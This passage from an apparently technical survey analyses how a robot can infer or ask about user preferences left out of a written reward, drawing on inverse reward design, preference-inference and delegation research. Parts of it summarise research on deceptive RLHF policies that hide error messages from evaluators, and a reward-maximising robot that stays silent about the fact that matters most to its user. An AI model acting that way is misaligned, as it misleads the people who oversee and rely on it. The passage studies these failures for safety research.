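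In the paper's lava example, the design setting contains no lava, so the robot crosses none there whatever reward the designer writes. The true weight on lava is therefore always multiplied by zero and drops out of both exp(β w*·φ̃) and Z(w*). If the prior treats the weights as independent, reading the reward doesn't change the robot's beliefs about lava.

The same calculation applies to the delivery robot. Suppose that β is 1, that the user is equally likely to mind interruptions or not, and that the user chose between the reward in case A and one that also subtracts 12 for each interruption. If the user believed the robot could not detect people, they would have expected it to take the hall under either reward, which is worth 5 whether or not they mind interruptions. If the user knew about the camera, omitting the penalty would have been worth 0.5 to a user who minds interruptions and 6.5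 to one who does not, while including it would have been worth 5 to both.

| What the user believed | Chance of omitting the penalty, if the user minds | Chance of omitting it, if not | Probability that the user minds, given the omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot cannot detect people | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The robot can detect people | 0.011 | 0.82 | 0.013 |

The omission is strong evidence of indifference if the user knew about the camera, but it is not evidence either way if they did not. The strength of the evidence also depends on the user's skill. If β were 0.1, the last figure in the table would be 0.42 instead of 0.013.

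The method assumes the robot knows the design setting, including what the designer believed about the robot. It also assumes there is a true reward to recover, which Mechergui and Sreedharan dispute.

### Planning with an uncertain reward

A robot that is unsure of the reward could maximise the expected reward, but that amounts to using the average weight for each feature. If lava is as likely to be good as bad, its average weight is zero, and the robot drives through it.

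The researchers therefore have the robot draw a sample of possible weights from its posterior and choose the route that does best in the worst case:

choose ξ to maximise min over w of w·φ(ξ).

The robot can find the worst case once for the whole route or separately at each step. Finding it at each step is more cautious, because a different set of weights can apply to each square. It also worked considerably better in a preliminary comparison. The researchers suggest that this is because, for each kind of bad terrain, the sample then needs to include only one set of weights that penalises it, whereas the whole-route method needs a single set that penalises every kind.

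Worst-case planning also needs a reference point, because only differences between rewards have meaning, and the choice of reference point can change what the robot does. Suppose the office is occupied and the delivery robot does not know whether its user minds interruptions. If the hall is the reference point, the shortcut is worth 3 more if the user does not mind and 9 less if they do. The shortcut's worst case is −9, so the robot takes the hall. If the shortcut is the reference point, the hall is worth 3 less if the user does not mind and 9 more if they do. The hall's worst case is −3, so the robot takes the shortcut.

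In the preliminary comparison, the best reference point was the robot's average behaviour in the design setting. For the delivery robot, that would be its average behaviour in the hall. The researchers attribute this result to the similarity between their design and test maps, and expect the best choice to vary by situation.

### The lava experiments

The experiments took place in a simulated grid called Lavaland, where a robot had to reach a target quickly while staying off grass and lava. The design maps were 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and the test maps also contained 5 per cent lava. The researchers compared robots that took the written reward literally with robots that used inverse reward design and worst-case planning, and measured how often each kind entered lava.

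In the simplest version, the robot had a sensor for lava that the reward did not mention. In another, two sensors gave matching readings for every kind of terrain on the design maps, but on the test maps one sensor read lava as grass and the other read it as the target. The written reward used only one of the sensors, but a reward based on the other would have worked equally well on the design maps, so the cautious robot headed for terrain that both sensors identified as the target. The robots using inverse reward design reliably avoided lava in these simple versions.

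In a harder version of the experiment, the robot had no lava sensor. It received 50 numbers for each square, whose typical values depended on the terrain, and the designer fitted a reward to 1,000 examples of dirt, grass and target. The cautious robot still avoided lava in most runs, because many rewards that fitted the examples would have penalised lava. Every method did much worse when the reward depended on the output of a program that classified each square as dirt, grass or target, because the program often misclassified lava as one of these.

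These results show that a robot can avoid a harm its designer forgot, even when nobody has named the harm. The designers were simulated, so the results do not test how well the model describes real designers. The researchers acknowledge that real people may make systematic mistakes that the model does not allow for.

### Inferring preferences from silence

*Inverse Reward Design* compares its method to how people interpret language. Someone who hears "some of the apples are red" usually concludes that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant "all" would have said so. The listener can infer this from the omission only if the speaker knew about all the apples.

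A simpler calculation than the one above shows how much the delivery robot can learn from its user's silence about interruptions. Let the prior probability that the user minds be 1/2, and let q be the probability that the user had occupancy in mind when writing the reward. A user who minds and had it in mind leaves it out with probability 0.1, perhaps because they were in a hurry. Every other user leaves it out for certain. A user who minds therefore omits it with probability 0.1q + (1 − q) = 1 − 0.9q, and a user who doesn't mind omits it with probability 1. Given the omission, the probability that the user minds is

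p = (1 − 0.9q) / (2 − 0.9q).

When the office is occupied, the shortcut is worth 8 − 12p on average and the hall is worth 5. The robot should take the shortcut only if p is below 0.25, which requires q to be above about 0.74.

| Chance that the user had occupancy in mind (q) | Probability that the user minds (p) | Expected worth of the shortcut, office occupied | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 2.0 | Hall |
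| 0.5 | 0.35 | 3.7 | Hall |
| 1 | 0.09 | 6.9 | Shortcut |

A user has occupancy in mind, in the relevant sense, only if they think of it as something the robot might act on, so a user who believes the robot cannot detect people should count towards q = 0.

The result also depends on how often people leave out things they care about. If a user who minds and has occupancy in mind omits it with probability m, then even at q = 1 the probability that they mind is m/(1 + m). When m is above 1/3, this exceeds 0.25, so silence alone never justifies the shortcut in this example. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's comparison with contracts suggests that m could be high, since people may leave out a term because it is too much trouble to write.

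### Misjudging what the user had in mind

If the robot assumes that q is 1 when it is really 0, it takes the shortcut through an occupied office and gets 2 on average, which is 3 less than it would get by taking the hall. If it assumes that q is 0 when it is really 1, it takes the hall and loses about 1.9.

People often plan with a simplified picture of their surroundings, and an observer who overlooks this can badly misjudge what they want. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) call such a picture a construal in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*. In their example, Alice prefers a bakery to a fast food restaurant, but she can reach the bakery only through a building that she wrongly thinks is locked, so she goes to the restaurant. An observer who assumes she knows the building is unlocked will conclude that she prefers fast food. The paper makes the same point about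 public policy: if people do not know they are eligible for financial support, their failure to apply does not show that they don't want it.

The usual way to infer preferences from behaviour is to find the reward R that best explains it, assuming that the person understands how the world works. Rane and colleagues instead infer the reward and the person's construal together. They also cite a limit on how much worse the agent can do if it ignores the construal:

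difference in value ≤ γ × Rmax / (1 − γ)² × mismatch.

Rmax is the largest possible reward or penalty for one step, γ is the discount factor, and the mismatch measures how far the person's construal is from the truth. The limit grows quickly, but a large limit does not mean the actual loss is large. If γ is 0.9 and Rmax is 1, the limit is 90 times the mismatch, but the values of two policies can differ by at most 20. So the limit is uninformative once the mismatch, which can be as high as 2, exceeds about 0.22.

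Their simulations are more direct evidence. Each simulated person walked through three mazes, and each maze had a pink goal and a yellow goal. Some walls had gaps, which some of the people did not notice. One person who missed the gaps preferred pink, but only one maze had a route to pink that didn't use a gap, so this person went to yellow in the other two. A program that inferred only the reward concluded with high confidence that this person preferred yellow. A program that also inferred whether the person had noticed the gaps correctly concluded that they preferred pink.

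The researchers then showed the same walks to 100 people. In the difficult case, 70 per cent correctly said that the walker preferred pink, compared with 98 or 99 per cent in each of the three easier cases. People's answers correlated more closely with the program that inferred both (0.97) than with the one that inferred only the reward (0.76), although four cases are too few for the difference to mean much. The programs' task was also easy because the researchers had specified which feature a person might overlook, whereas a delivery robot would have to consider everything its user might have overlooked.

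*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) studies a related mistake, in which the robot is wrong about the options a person chose from. In its example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging because they didn't notice a cheaper and larger packet beside it. A robot that assumes the shopper compared the two concludes that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

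In simulated grids, the person chose from one set of possible demonstrations while the robot assumed another. The typical mistake did no harm, since the median loss was zero for every kind of mistake. One kind was much worse than the rest, with an average loss of 2.06 and a maximum of 24.7. In these cases, the best demonstration was missing from the person's set, and each set contained demonstrations that the other lacked. The person's choice could then be the worst option in the robot's set, and the robot then learned the opposite of what the person wanted.

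Freedman and colleagues tentatively advise robots to assume that people had many options. Their results support this when the person's own options include the best one, because the robot then did slightly better on average than if it had known the true set. But the advice could mislead the delivery robot. A user who never thought of occupancy could choose only the reward without a penalty. If the robot assumes that the user also considered a reward with a penalty, it will reason that a user who minds interruptions would have chosen the worse of the two. Its estimate of the probability that the user minds therefore falls from 0.5 to 0.013, as in the earlier table, when it should have stayed at 0.5.

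### Feedback from people who see less than the agent

An agent can also learn from what people say about its behaviour afterwards, but they may not have seen everything it did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train language models in which people compare pairs of outputs. In the paper's model, a person judges each behaviour by its average value over everything they think might have happened, given what they saw.

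Suppose the delivery robot's user sees only a log of travel times. A 2-minute trip always means that the robot went through an occupied office, so it is worth −4 to the user. But the user thinks there is only a 20 per cent chance that the robot interrupted anyone, and so values the trip at 8 − 12 × 0.2 = 5.6. This is 0.6 more than the value of a 5-minute trip through the hall. With β = 1, the model predicts that the user will choose the faster trip about 65 per cent of the time. If the robot assumes that the user saw everything, it will learn from these choices to interrupt people.

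A robot that knows what the user believes can correct for this. If c is the penalty for an interruption, the robot can solve 8 − 0.2c = 5.6 and find that c is 12. But if the user is certain that the trip interrupted nobody, c is multiplied by zero and the feedback is consistent with any value of c. Lang and colleagues use the term "ambiguity" for what the feedback leaves undetermined, and give an exact formula for it. They also prove that when there is no ambiguity, a small error about the user's beliefs leads to only a small error about the user's values.

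Another of their results concerns training that ignores the limits on what people see. They assume that what happened fully determines what a person sees. If training produces a policy that looks best, and the truly best policy does not look best, the trained policy must have at least one of two faults. It may lead people to overestimate it more than they would overestimate the best policy, for instance by hiding error messages when software fails to install. Or it may sacrifice real value to stop people from underestimating it, for instance by filling the log with details the user does not want to read.

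They tested four versions of the software example with simulated feedback. Ordinary training never found the best policy, while training that accounted for the person's beliefs found it in three versions. The researchers attribute one of those successes to luck, because the feedback left the answer ambiguous. So the correction can work when the agent knows the person's beliefs exactly, which is unlikely in practice.

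Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, try to make the approach more realistic. They point out that people do not assign probabilities to every possible sequence of events. In their model, a person thinks in terms of a few features and has a belief about how strongly each is present. The true value of a behaviour is the sum of its real feature strengths, each multiplied by how much the person likes that feature. The person's feedback is the same sum, but with the strengths the person believes are present in place of the real ones.

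In one example, a person evaluates blocks of code for security vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity (whether the code works). One block works but contains a vulnerability that the person misses. Its real feature values are (1, 0, 0, 1), but the person believes they are (0, 0, 0, 1). If the person never notices a vulnerability in any block, an agent can't learn from their feedback how much they dislike vulnerabilities. The feedback is even consistent with liking them.

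One more block can solve the problem. Suppose the person sees the vulnerability in another block with strengths (1, 0, 0, 1) and rates it −3, after giving the apparently sound block a 2. The difference shows that a vulnerability is worth −5 to them. An agent that knows the person missed the vulnerability in the earlier block can then correct its rating from 2 to −3. So the person can be wrong about some examples, as long as they judge enough others correctly and the agent knows which ones they got wrong. Similarly, the user of the delivery robot might need to see only one interruption.

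Lang and Forré also prove that the agent can sometimes use a broader model in place of an exact model of the person's beliefs. This works if the broader model can represent every combination of values and feedback that the exact one could and leaves no ambiguity of its own. They suggest building such models from large general-purpose AI systems, but their paper is theoretical and they do not test the idea.

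### Asking about what the user did not mention

If the robot cannot tell why the user left something out, it can ask. When the office is occupied and p is above 0.25, the robot would take the hall without asking. With probability 1 − p, the answer lets it take the shortcut and gain 3, so asking is worth 3(1 − p) per trip. When p is below 0.25, the robot would take the shortcut without asking. With probability p, the answer prevents a loss of 9, so asking is worth 9p. Asking is worth the most at p = 0.25, where it gains 2.25, compared with 1.5 at p = 0.5 and 0.8 at p = 0.09.

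*Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) describes a common alternative, which measures feedback by how much it changes the agent's beliefs about the reward. By that measure, the question would be most useful at p = 0.5, when the robot is most uncertain. The two measures differ because an answer helps the user only if it changes what the robot does.

A real agent may have many questions it could ask, and *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) presents a method for choosing among them. The agent divides the features of its surroundings into those it knows it may change (free), those it knows it may not change (locked), and those it is unsure about (unknown). It treats every unknown feature as locked until the user gives permission to change it.

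In their example, a robot has to turn off a switch. The fastest route crosses a carpet and makes it dirty. Three slower routes all require opening a door, and two of them also require moving a box. The user has not mentioned carpets, boxes or doors. The method has four steps:

1. Find the best policy if the robot could change every unknown feature, and list the unknown features that it changes. Here the list contains only the carpet.
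2. Lock each combination of the listed features in turn, find the best policy that remains, and add any new features that it changes. Stop when every combination has been covered. The list now contains the carpet, the door and two boxes. The robot never needs to ask about a third box or another door, because no best policy would change them.
3. For each question about k listed features, find the largest regret. This is the most the robot could lose by asking that question instead of another one of the same size, whatever the user turns out to allow.
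4. Ask the question whose largest regret is smallest.

Suppose the carpet route is worth 10, the routes that move a box are worth 6 and 5, the route that only opens the door is worth 4, and a long detour that changes nothing is worth 0. If the robot can ask about one feature, it asks about the carpet, which risks a regret of 4. Asking about the door risks a regret of 10, because the user might have allowed the carpet. If the robot can ask about two features, it asks about the carpet and the door. In the worst case, the user forbids the carpet, allows the door, and would have allowed the more useful box, for a regret of 6 − 4 = 2.

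Two further results reduce computation. The robot can ignore a feature if it doesn't appear in the worst case for any question under consideration. It can also skip a question that covers no features from an earlier question's worst case beyond those the earlier question covered, because the new question's largest regret must be at least as high as the earlier one's.

The researchers tested the method on 1,500 small grids with ten carpets each, where the robot could ask one question about several carpets. The method found the best question in every case they could check against an exhaustive search, and took much less time than the search. A simpler method that built the question one step at a time did almost as well for questions about a few carpets but fell behind for larger ones. The advantage was greatest when all ten carpets mattered and the robot could ask about four.

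This method needs a safe policy to fall back on, such as the long detour. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) considers a robot that does not have one. The robot asks about one feature at a time, trying to use as few questions as possible, until it finds a safe policy or proves that none exists. Suppose one route changes features 1 and 2, another changes features 1 and 3, and the user allows changes to features 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 0.5, 0.6 and 0.6. Starting with feature 1 takes 1.7 questions on average, because both routes depend on it and a refusal ends the search immediately. Starting with feature 2, which the user is more likely to allow, and turning to feature 3 if the user refuses takes 2.24.

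These methods address whether the robot may change something, which is not quite the same as whether it may act on what it sees. A user who lets the delivery robot interrupt people might still object to how it uses its camera. The robot would need to ask about that separately, because using the camera does not change any feature of the office.

### The cost of questions and the cost of caution

Questions take up the user's time, and a robot with thousands of sensor readings could ask about any of them. Zhang and colleagues reduce the number of questions by ignoring features that could not affect the best policy. In tests of the 2020 method, the robot needed only a few questions on average with 10 to 14 carpets, and fewer than ten in a larger grid with 40. But the methods assume that permission for one carpet reveals nothing about the next. A user who has already answered questions about two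 carpets might reasonably expect the robot to apply those answers to a third.

Choosing the questions can also take too long. In the worst case, the time needed to find the relevant features doubles with each added feature. This may help explain why minimax-regret querying solved none of Mechergui and Sreedharan's problems within 30 minutes.

The form of a question affects how hard it is to answer. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) points out that whole policies are hard to compare, and that a detailed record of one possible course of events may include much irrelevant detail. It suggests summaries that count the relevant events. For example, if the delivery robot makes 12 trips a day and finds the office occupied on half of them, it could ask whether saving 18 minutes a day would be worth six interruptions.

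All these questions require the robot to have the right feature on its list. *Reasoning about Unforeseen Possibilities During Policy Learning* (2018) studies an agent that can ask a more open question. In its example, an agent that manages a barley farm knows that high yield and high protein matter, and asks an expert what else matters. The expert answers that bad publicity does, which is true but leaves out fungus outbreaks. An open question can reveal something the agent had not considered, but if the answer omits a feature, the agent still has to interpret that omission.

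If the robot doesn't ask, it can protect the user only by being cautious. *Inverse Reward Design* acknowledges that its robot avoids anything unfamiliar, whether lava or a giant pot of gold. The worst-case rule also ignores how likely the worst case is. With the hall as its reference point, the delivery robot would never take the shortcut through an occupied office if at least one set of weights in its sample penalised interruptions. Even if the chance that the user minds were only 1 per cent, so that the shortcut was worth 7.88 on average and the hall 5, the robot would still take the hall.

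In case A, a user who does not mind interruptions loses 1.5 per trip to caution, which is the whole value of the camera, in units where a minute's delay counts as 1. A single answer could recover that loss on every later trip, or 150 over 100 trips, so even a long conversation would be worthwhile. The argument for asking is much weaker for a task the robot will do only once.

### Dependence on the prior

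The robot's conclusions depend heavily on its prior probability that the user minds. In the inference from silence, if the robot is certain that the user had occupancy in mind, it takes the shortcut with a prior of 1/2 but would take the hall with a prior above 10/13, or about 0.77. If it is certain that the user did not have occupancy in mind, the omission carries no information, and the robot would take the shortcut with a prior below 0.25.

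This is a serious difficulty because the robot depends most on its prior when the user has overlooked the feature, which is also when the user is least able to help. A prior based on what people generally care about, such as the language model's estimates in the work of Merker and colleagues, could help. Most people would guess that office workers dislike interruptions, and a robot could learn this from ordinary text. Such a prior would be less reliable for an unusual user or an unfamiliar feature.

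The robot's prior also has to include the reward the user actually wants. *Inverse Reward Design* considers only rewards that are weighted sums of the features the robot is given. If those features were the red, green and blue values of each square, every weighted sum might be far from what the designer wanted, in which case no amount of evidence would lead the robot to the right reward. Likewise, a delivery robot whose prior left out the possibility that people mind interruptions could not infer from an omission that they do, and would not know to ask.

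The minimax-regret method of 2018 avoids part of this problem because it uses no probabilities about what the user will allow. It still needs a list of features and an estimate of what each policy is worth. It also ignores the information in the user's omission, treating a feature the user probably considered and accepted the same as one the user never thought of.

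## Whether ignoring is enough when the user knows what the agent can see

In case A, a robot that ignored occupancy gave the user the best result available. This no longer holds in case B, where the shortcut takes 3 minutes instead of 9 when the office is empty, perhaps because someone has fitted a door that the robot can push open. Everything else is the same: the hall takes 5 minutes, the shortcut takes 2 when people are at work, both conditions are equally likely, and an interruption carries a penalty of 12 for the user.

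| Policy | Written reward, office occupied | Written reward, office empty | Expected written reward | Expected worth to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the hall | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Always the shortcut | 8 | 7 | 7.5 | 1.5 |
| Shortcut only when occupied | 8 | 5 | 6.5 | 0.5 |
| Shortcut only when empty | 5 | 7 | 6 | 6 |

The shortcut now earns more written reward than the hall whether or not anyone is in the office, so the robot takes it on every trip. It does so with the camera on or off, and under all three meanings of "ignore." Half of the trips interrupt someone, so the policy is worth only 1.5 to the user.

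Suppose someone now reminds the user about interruptions and asks what the robot should do. A user who thinks the robot is blind sees two possible policies and prefers the hall, worth 5, to the shortcut, worth 1.5. A user who knows about the camera sees four possible policies and wants the robot to take the hall when the office is occupied and the shortcut when it is empty, which is worth 6. The two users have the same preferences and the same robot, and they want different policies only because one of them knows about the camera. In case A, both would have asked for the hall.

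### The condition under which ignoring suffices

Let u(a, x) be the worth to the user of action a when the ignored feature has the value x, and let a₀ be the action that a blind agent chooses by the written reward. Ignoring suffices if no policy open to the agent, blind or sighted, would serve the user better than a₀. The best sighted policy can choose separately for each x, so the condition is

E[u(a₀, x)] = E[max u(a, x)].

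This holds exactly when a₀ is a best action for the user at every value of x that can occur. The gap max u(a, x) − u(a₀, x) is never negative, because a₀ is one of the actions in the maximum. The two sides differ by the average of this gap over x, which is zero exactly when the gap is zero at every x with positive probability. If several blind actions tie on the written reward, each of them has to be best at every possible x.

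The shortfall has two parts:

E[max u(a, x)] − E[u(a₀, x)] = (E[max u(a, x)] − max E[u(a, x)]) + (max E[u(a, x)] − E[u(a₀, x)]).

The first bracket is the value, under the user's full preferences, of the information that a blind agent gives up. The second is the loss from using the wrong reward to choose among the blind policies. Neither can be negative, so ignoring the features is enough only when both are zero. In case B, the shortfall is (6 − 5) + (5 − 1.5) = 4.5, with 1 from lost information and 3.5 from the wrong reward.

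A user who thinks the agent is blind compares it with the best blind policy, and so has only the second loss to complain about. Learning about the sensor adds the first. Different travel times for the shortcut produce every combination of the two:

| Shortcut time, occupied / empty | Blind robot's route | Loss from lost information | Loss from the wrong reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 / 9 minutes (case A) | Hall | 0 | 0 |
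| 2 / 6 minutes | Shortcut | 0 | 5 |
| 2 / 3 minutes (case B) | Shortcut | 1 | 3.5 |
| 9 / 3 minutes | Hall | 1 | 0 |

In the last row, people in the office get in the robot's way and slow it down. A blind robot keeps to the hall, and a user who thinks the robot is blind could not ask for more. A user who knows about the camera would want it to take the shortcut when the office is empty. A robot that used everything it saw would do that, because avoiding people also saves time.

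Case B needs two repairs: the robot has to look, and it has to choose by the user's full preferences instead of the written reward. With both repairs, the user gets 6. If the robot looks but keeps the written reward, the user gets 1.5. If it chooses by the full preferences without looking, it takes the hall and the user gets 5.

### Withholding information from an agent with the same aims

A more general result covers agents that share the user's preferences. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) models a person and an AI assistant who each observe part of a situation and receive the same payoff. The assistant can act, leave the decision to the person, or stand down. Case B fits this model if acting means taking the shortcut, standing down means taking the hall, and the payoff is the outcome's worth to the user.

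Garber and colleagues compare the two players' observations before and after adding noise, which they call garbling. A garbling is independent if it distorts each player's observation separately. It is coordinated if a random draw, unrelated to the situation, selects which of several independent garblings to apply. One arrangement of observations is more informative than another if a coordinated garbling turns the first into the second. They show, as a corollary of a theorem by Lehrer, Rosenberg and Shmaya, that one arrangement is more informative than another if and only if its best joint payoff is at least as high in every such game.

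Blinding the robot is a garbling that replaces every camera reading with the same blank and leaves the user's observations unchanged. It therefore cannot raise the best joint payoff, which falls from 6 to 5 in case B. If the camera is instead noisy and right with probability p, the shortcut is worth 7p − 4(1 − p) = 11p − 4 after a reading of "empty". This exceeds the hall's 5 only if p is above 9/11, or about 0.82. A camera that is right 90 per cent of the time gives a best joint payoff of 5.45, but below the 9/11 threshold the pair can do no better than the hall.

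The result requires a finite game in which the players share one payoff and both know how the game is set up, and it compares the best pairs of policies they could follow. The noise must also be coordinated, because noise that depends on both observations can pass information between the players. For example, overwriting the user's screen with the robot's camera reading would count as a garbling in the broad sense, but it would inform the user.

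Case A does not contradict the theorem, which requires the robot and the user to share a payoff. In Case A they do not, because the robot maximises the written reward and the user cares about something else. If the user has never heard of the camera, another condition fails, because the two players no longer agree on what the game is. The theorem supports looking when the agent has the user's full preferences and the user knows what it can see.

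### Delegating to an agent with somewhat different aims

Real agents usually share some of their users' aims. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, ask when a person should hand a decision to such an agent. People already do this with financial advisers, who know more than they do but charge fees they would rather not pay. Their answer depends on the agent's accuracy, how closely its values match the person's, and its reach, meaning the options and problems open to it.

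A very demanding standard is to prefer the agent's choice to one's own in every possible decision. If the two have the same values, this is equivalent to what Dorst and colleagues call total trust. For every quantity X and threshold t,

E[X, given that the agent expects X to be at least t] ≥ t,

where the outer expectation is the person's own. An overconfident agent fails this test even with perfect values. Suppose a robot has the user's full preferences but believes its camera is right 95 per cent of the time, when the true figure is 75. After a reading of "empty", it values the shortcut at 6.45 and takes it. The true value is 4.25, so the policy averages 4.63 and the user would have done better to order the hall.

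Herrmann and colleagues prove that if the values may differ as well, the standard requires near-perfect alignment. The agent would have to share every strict preference between acts that the person would have after learning exactly what the agent believes and wants. The proof assumes that the agent is certain of its own beliefs and values, and that the available acts include combinations that follow one act in some circumstances and another in the rest. With such a wide choice of acts, any disagreement will matter in some decision.

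Delegating one kind of decision is much easier to justify. The user can calculate the expected loss from mistakes by multiplying each mistake's probability by its size and adding the results, then delegate if the agent's total is no higher than her own. In case B, taking the shortcut through an occupied office loses 5 − (−4) = 9 compared with taking the hall, and taking the hall past an empty office loses 7 − 5 = 2 compared with taking the shortcut. If the user orders the robot to take the hall, she makes the second mistake on half of the trips, for an expected loss of 1. If the robot follows the written reward, it makes the first mistake on half of the trips, for an expected loss of 4.5, so the user should not delegate the choice to it.

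Now give the robot a penalty of 4 for each interruption, a third of the right size, and let it know how accurate its camera is:

| Camera accuracy | What the robot does | Expected worth to the user | Expected loss from mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | Always takes the shortcut | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| 0.75 | Shortcut when the camera shows an empty office | 4.63 | 1.38 |
| 0.9 | Shortcut when the camera shows an empty office | 5.45 | 0.55 |
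| 1 | Shortcut when the camera shows an empty office | 6 | 0 |

The user should delegate this decision if the camera is right more than nine times in eleven, even though the robot underestimates how bad an interruption is. The same robot would be a bad choice on a day when the hall takes 7 minutes. The hall is then worth 3, and the robot values a trip through an occupied office at 8 − 4 = 4, so it would interrupt people for an outcome worth −4 to the user.

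Better information can also fail to make up for different aims. In an example from Herrmann and colleagues, Alice can open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability, or leave it and get nothing. Opening it earns her 2 on average, so she would open it. Bob can first look into another box and rule out one of the three amounts. If he wanted what Alice wants, letting him decide would earn her 2.33 on average. But Bob's payoff from opening the box is either 4 more or 3 less than hers, with equal chances, so letting him decide earns her only 1.92, less than if she decided herself.

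Reach complicates the calculation because an agent may face different problems from those the person would have faced. The loudspeaker, for example, gave the delivery robot an option the user never had in mind. To compare two sets of problems, Herrmann and colleagues propose a score equal to the losses from mistakes minus the gains from correct choices, with lower scores better. The losses include gains that the decision-maker passed up, so the score can favour delegation that lowers the expected payoff. In one of their examples, Alice would earn nothing on her own and would lose money on average after paying a cautious adviser $50, yet delegating gets the better score. A user who cares about expected worth should compare that directly.

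### Telling the user

The robot can also tell the user what it can see and let the user decide. This helps some users more than others. In case B, a user who has forgotten about interruptions gets 1.5 per trip and would get 6 once the robot mentioned both the people in the office and the camera. A user who remembers interruptions, thinks the robot is blind and has ordered it to keep to the hall would go from 5 to 6.

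A message can help even if it contains no information in the usual sense. Francetich and Schipper point out that the question "Have you considered this?" can affect someone who had never thought of a possibility, but should not affect someone who has considered it and given it zero probability. Asking "Have you thought about the people in the office?" may change the user's instructions even though it adds no new facts about the building. If the user still adds no penalty after being asked, the robot can then conclude that the user probably does not mind.

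Whether an agent will send the message depends on what it stands to gain. In the model of Francetich and Schipper, contractors mention high costs that the buyer has overlooked but not low ones, because of how this changes the contracts she offers. She wants a quantity q of some good, worth v(q) to her, from a contractor whose cost per unit is θ. A contract fixes a quantity and a payment t, so the contractor earns t − θq. The interaction has three steps:

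1. The contractor may point out costs that the buyer has not thought of. He says only that contractors with such costs exist, and does not reveal his own.
2. The buyer revises her beliefs and offers a menu of contracts. The relative odds of the costs she already knew about stay the same, unless she can work out that a contractor with one of those costs would have kept quiet.
3. The contractor picks a contract or walks away.

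Suppose the possible costs are 0.99, 1.99 and 2.99, and the buyer has overlooked only the highest. The two cheaper contractors then also want her to know about it. To stop a cheap contractor from posing as an expensive one, the buyer has to leave him some profit, and the possibility of an even more expensive contractor raises that profit. With more than three possible costs, a cheaper contractor may prefer to keep quiet. In one example with five, the cheapest contractor earns 278.98 by keeping quiet and expects 277.92 if he speaks, because he believes the buyer would then design her menu for expensive contractors.

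A contractor profits much more from staying silent about a low cost that the buyer has overlooked. Suppose the value function is still v(q) = 50q − 0.25q², and the buyer overlooks the cost of 0.99 and thinks costs of 1.99 and 2.99 are equally likely. Her best menu offers 284 for 96 units and 276 for 92. A contractor with a cost of 0.99 takes the first contract and earns 284 − 0.99 × 96 = 188.96. If he had told her that such a low cost was possible, she would have realised that only a contractor with that cost had a reason to say so. She would then have offered 98 for 98 units, which would have left him 0.98 and made her 189 better off.

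In ordinary models of disclosure, the listener protects herself by treating silence as bad news, which pushes the other side to speak. Francetich and Schipper cite earlier work by Heifetz, Meier and Schipper showing that this protection fails when the listener is unaware of the matter, because she cannot be suspicious of silence about something she has never thought of.

The same incentives apply to a robot that maximises the written reward in case B. Suppose that the user will order the best policy for themselves once they know the facts:

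| What the user has missed | Written reward if the robot is silent | Written reward if it speaks | What the robot does | Gain to the user from being told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| That people in the office mind interruptions | 7.5 | 6 | Stays silent | 4.5 |
| That the robot can see whether the office is empty | 5 | 6 | Speaks | 1 |

The second user has ordered the robot to keep to the hall, so the robot gains more freedom by explaining that it can tell when the shortcut is safe. It volunteers that fact but does not mention the one that matters more to the user.

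The form of the user's instructions affects this incentive. Auster and Pavoni (2024), in *Optimal delegation and information transmission under limited awareness*, study a principal who does not know every action available to the agent. If her contract lists only forbidden actions, the agent never has a reason to mention a new one, since he may already take anything she has not named. If it lists only permitted actions, he has to reveal a new action before he may take it. A written reward is closer to the first contract because it leaves the robot free to do anything it does not penalise. A rule that the robot may base its route only on observations the user has approved would give it a reason to mention the camera.

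Even then, the agent may be selective about what it reveals. Suppose a purchasing manager always wants to spend slightly more than head office would like, and head office sets a limit. Auster and Pavoni show that the manager gains by hiding options close to the limit that a fully informed head office would set, unless head office already knows of the option at that limit. In their model with quadratic preferences, suppose the manager's ideal spending is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and head office always prefers 0.1 less. A fully informed head office would allow anything up to 0.8. The manager does best to hide everything between about 0.72 and 0.88. Head office then permits the option at 0.88, because it is as close to 0.8 as the option at 0.72. If head office already knew about the option at 0.8, hiding others would not help the manager, and he would reveal everything.

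Auster and Pavoni also cite their survey of about 1,400 Italian retail investors. Less knowledgeable investors said they were offered fewer products, which they perceived as more extreme. This fits the model, although the answers were self-reported and advisers may have had other reasons for what they offered.

One remedy is a clause that lets the agent propose new actions after he has seen the circumstances. Auster and Pavoni find conditions under which this clause always benefits the principal, holding the initial disclosure fixed. But the clause also gives the agent less reason to reveal options at the start, since he can hold them back until they suit him. A robot that asked to use an empty office only when it was in a hurry would be using such a clause.

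### What it costs to explain

A robot that shares the user's preferences has no reason to hide the camera, but explaining it still takes the user's time. Work on planning for robots that cooperate with people treats this as a choice between explaining and behaving as the person expects. *AI Challenges in Human-Robot Cognitive Teaming* (2017) notes that explaining may require too much communication and that there may be no plan the person would find natural, and it recommends balancing the two approaches. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017), in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, make that choice part of planning. Their method considers possible changes to the person's understanding of the task while it searches for a plan, so the robot can accept a slightly worse plan to avoid a long explanation. They report that the approach was supported by studies in which a robot on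 a search and reconnaissance task worked with a human supervisor outside the scene.

In case B, suppose an explanation is as bad for the user as 5 minutes of delay. A user who has ordered the hall gains the equivalent of 1 minute per trip from knowing about the camera, so the explanation takes five trips to break even, and a robot with only one parcel to deliver should use the hall without explaining. A user who has forgotten about interruptions gains 4.5 minutes per trip, so the explanation is worthwhile by the second trip. A robot that considered only the burden of explaining would miss this difference.

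### Why an informed user might still want a blind robot

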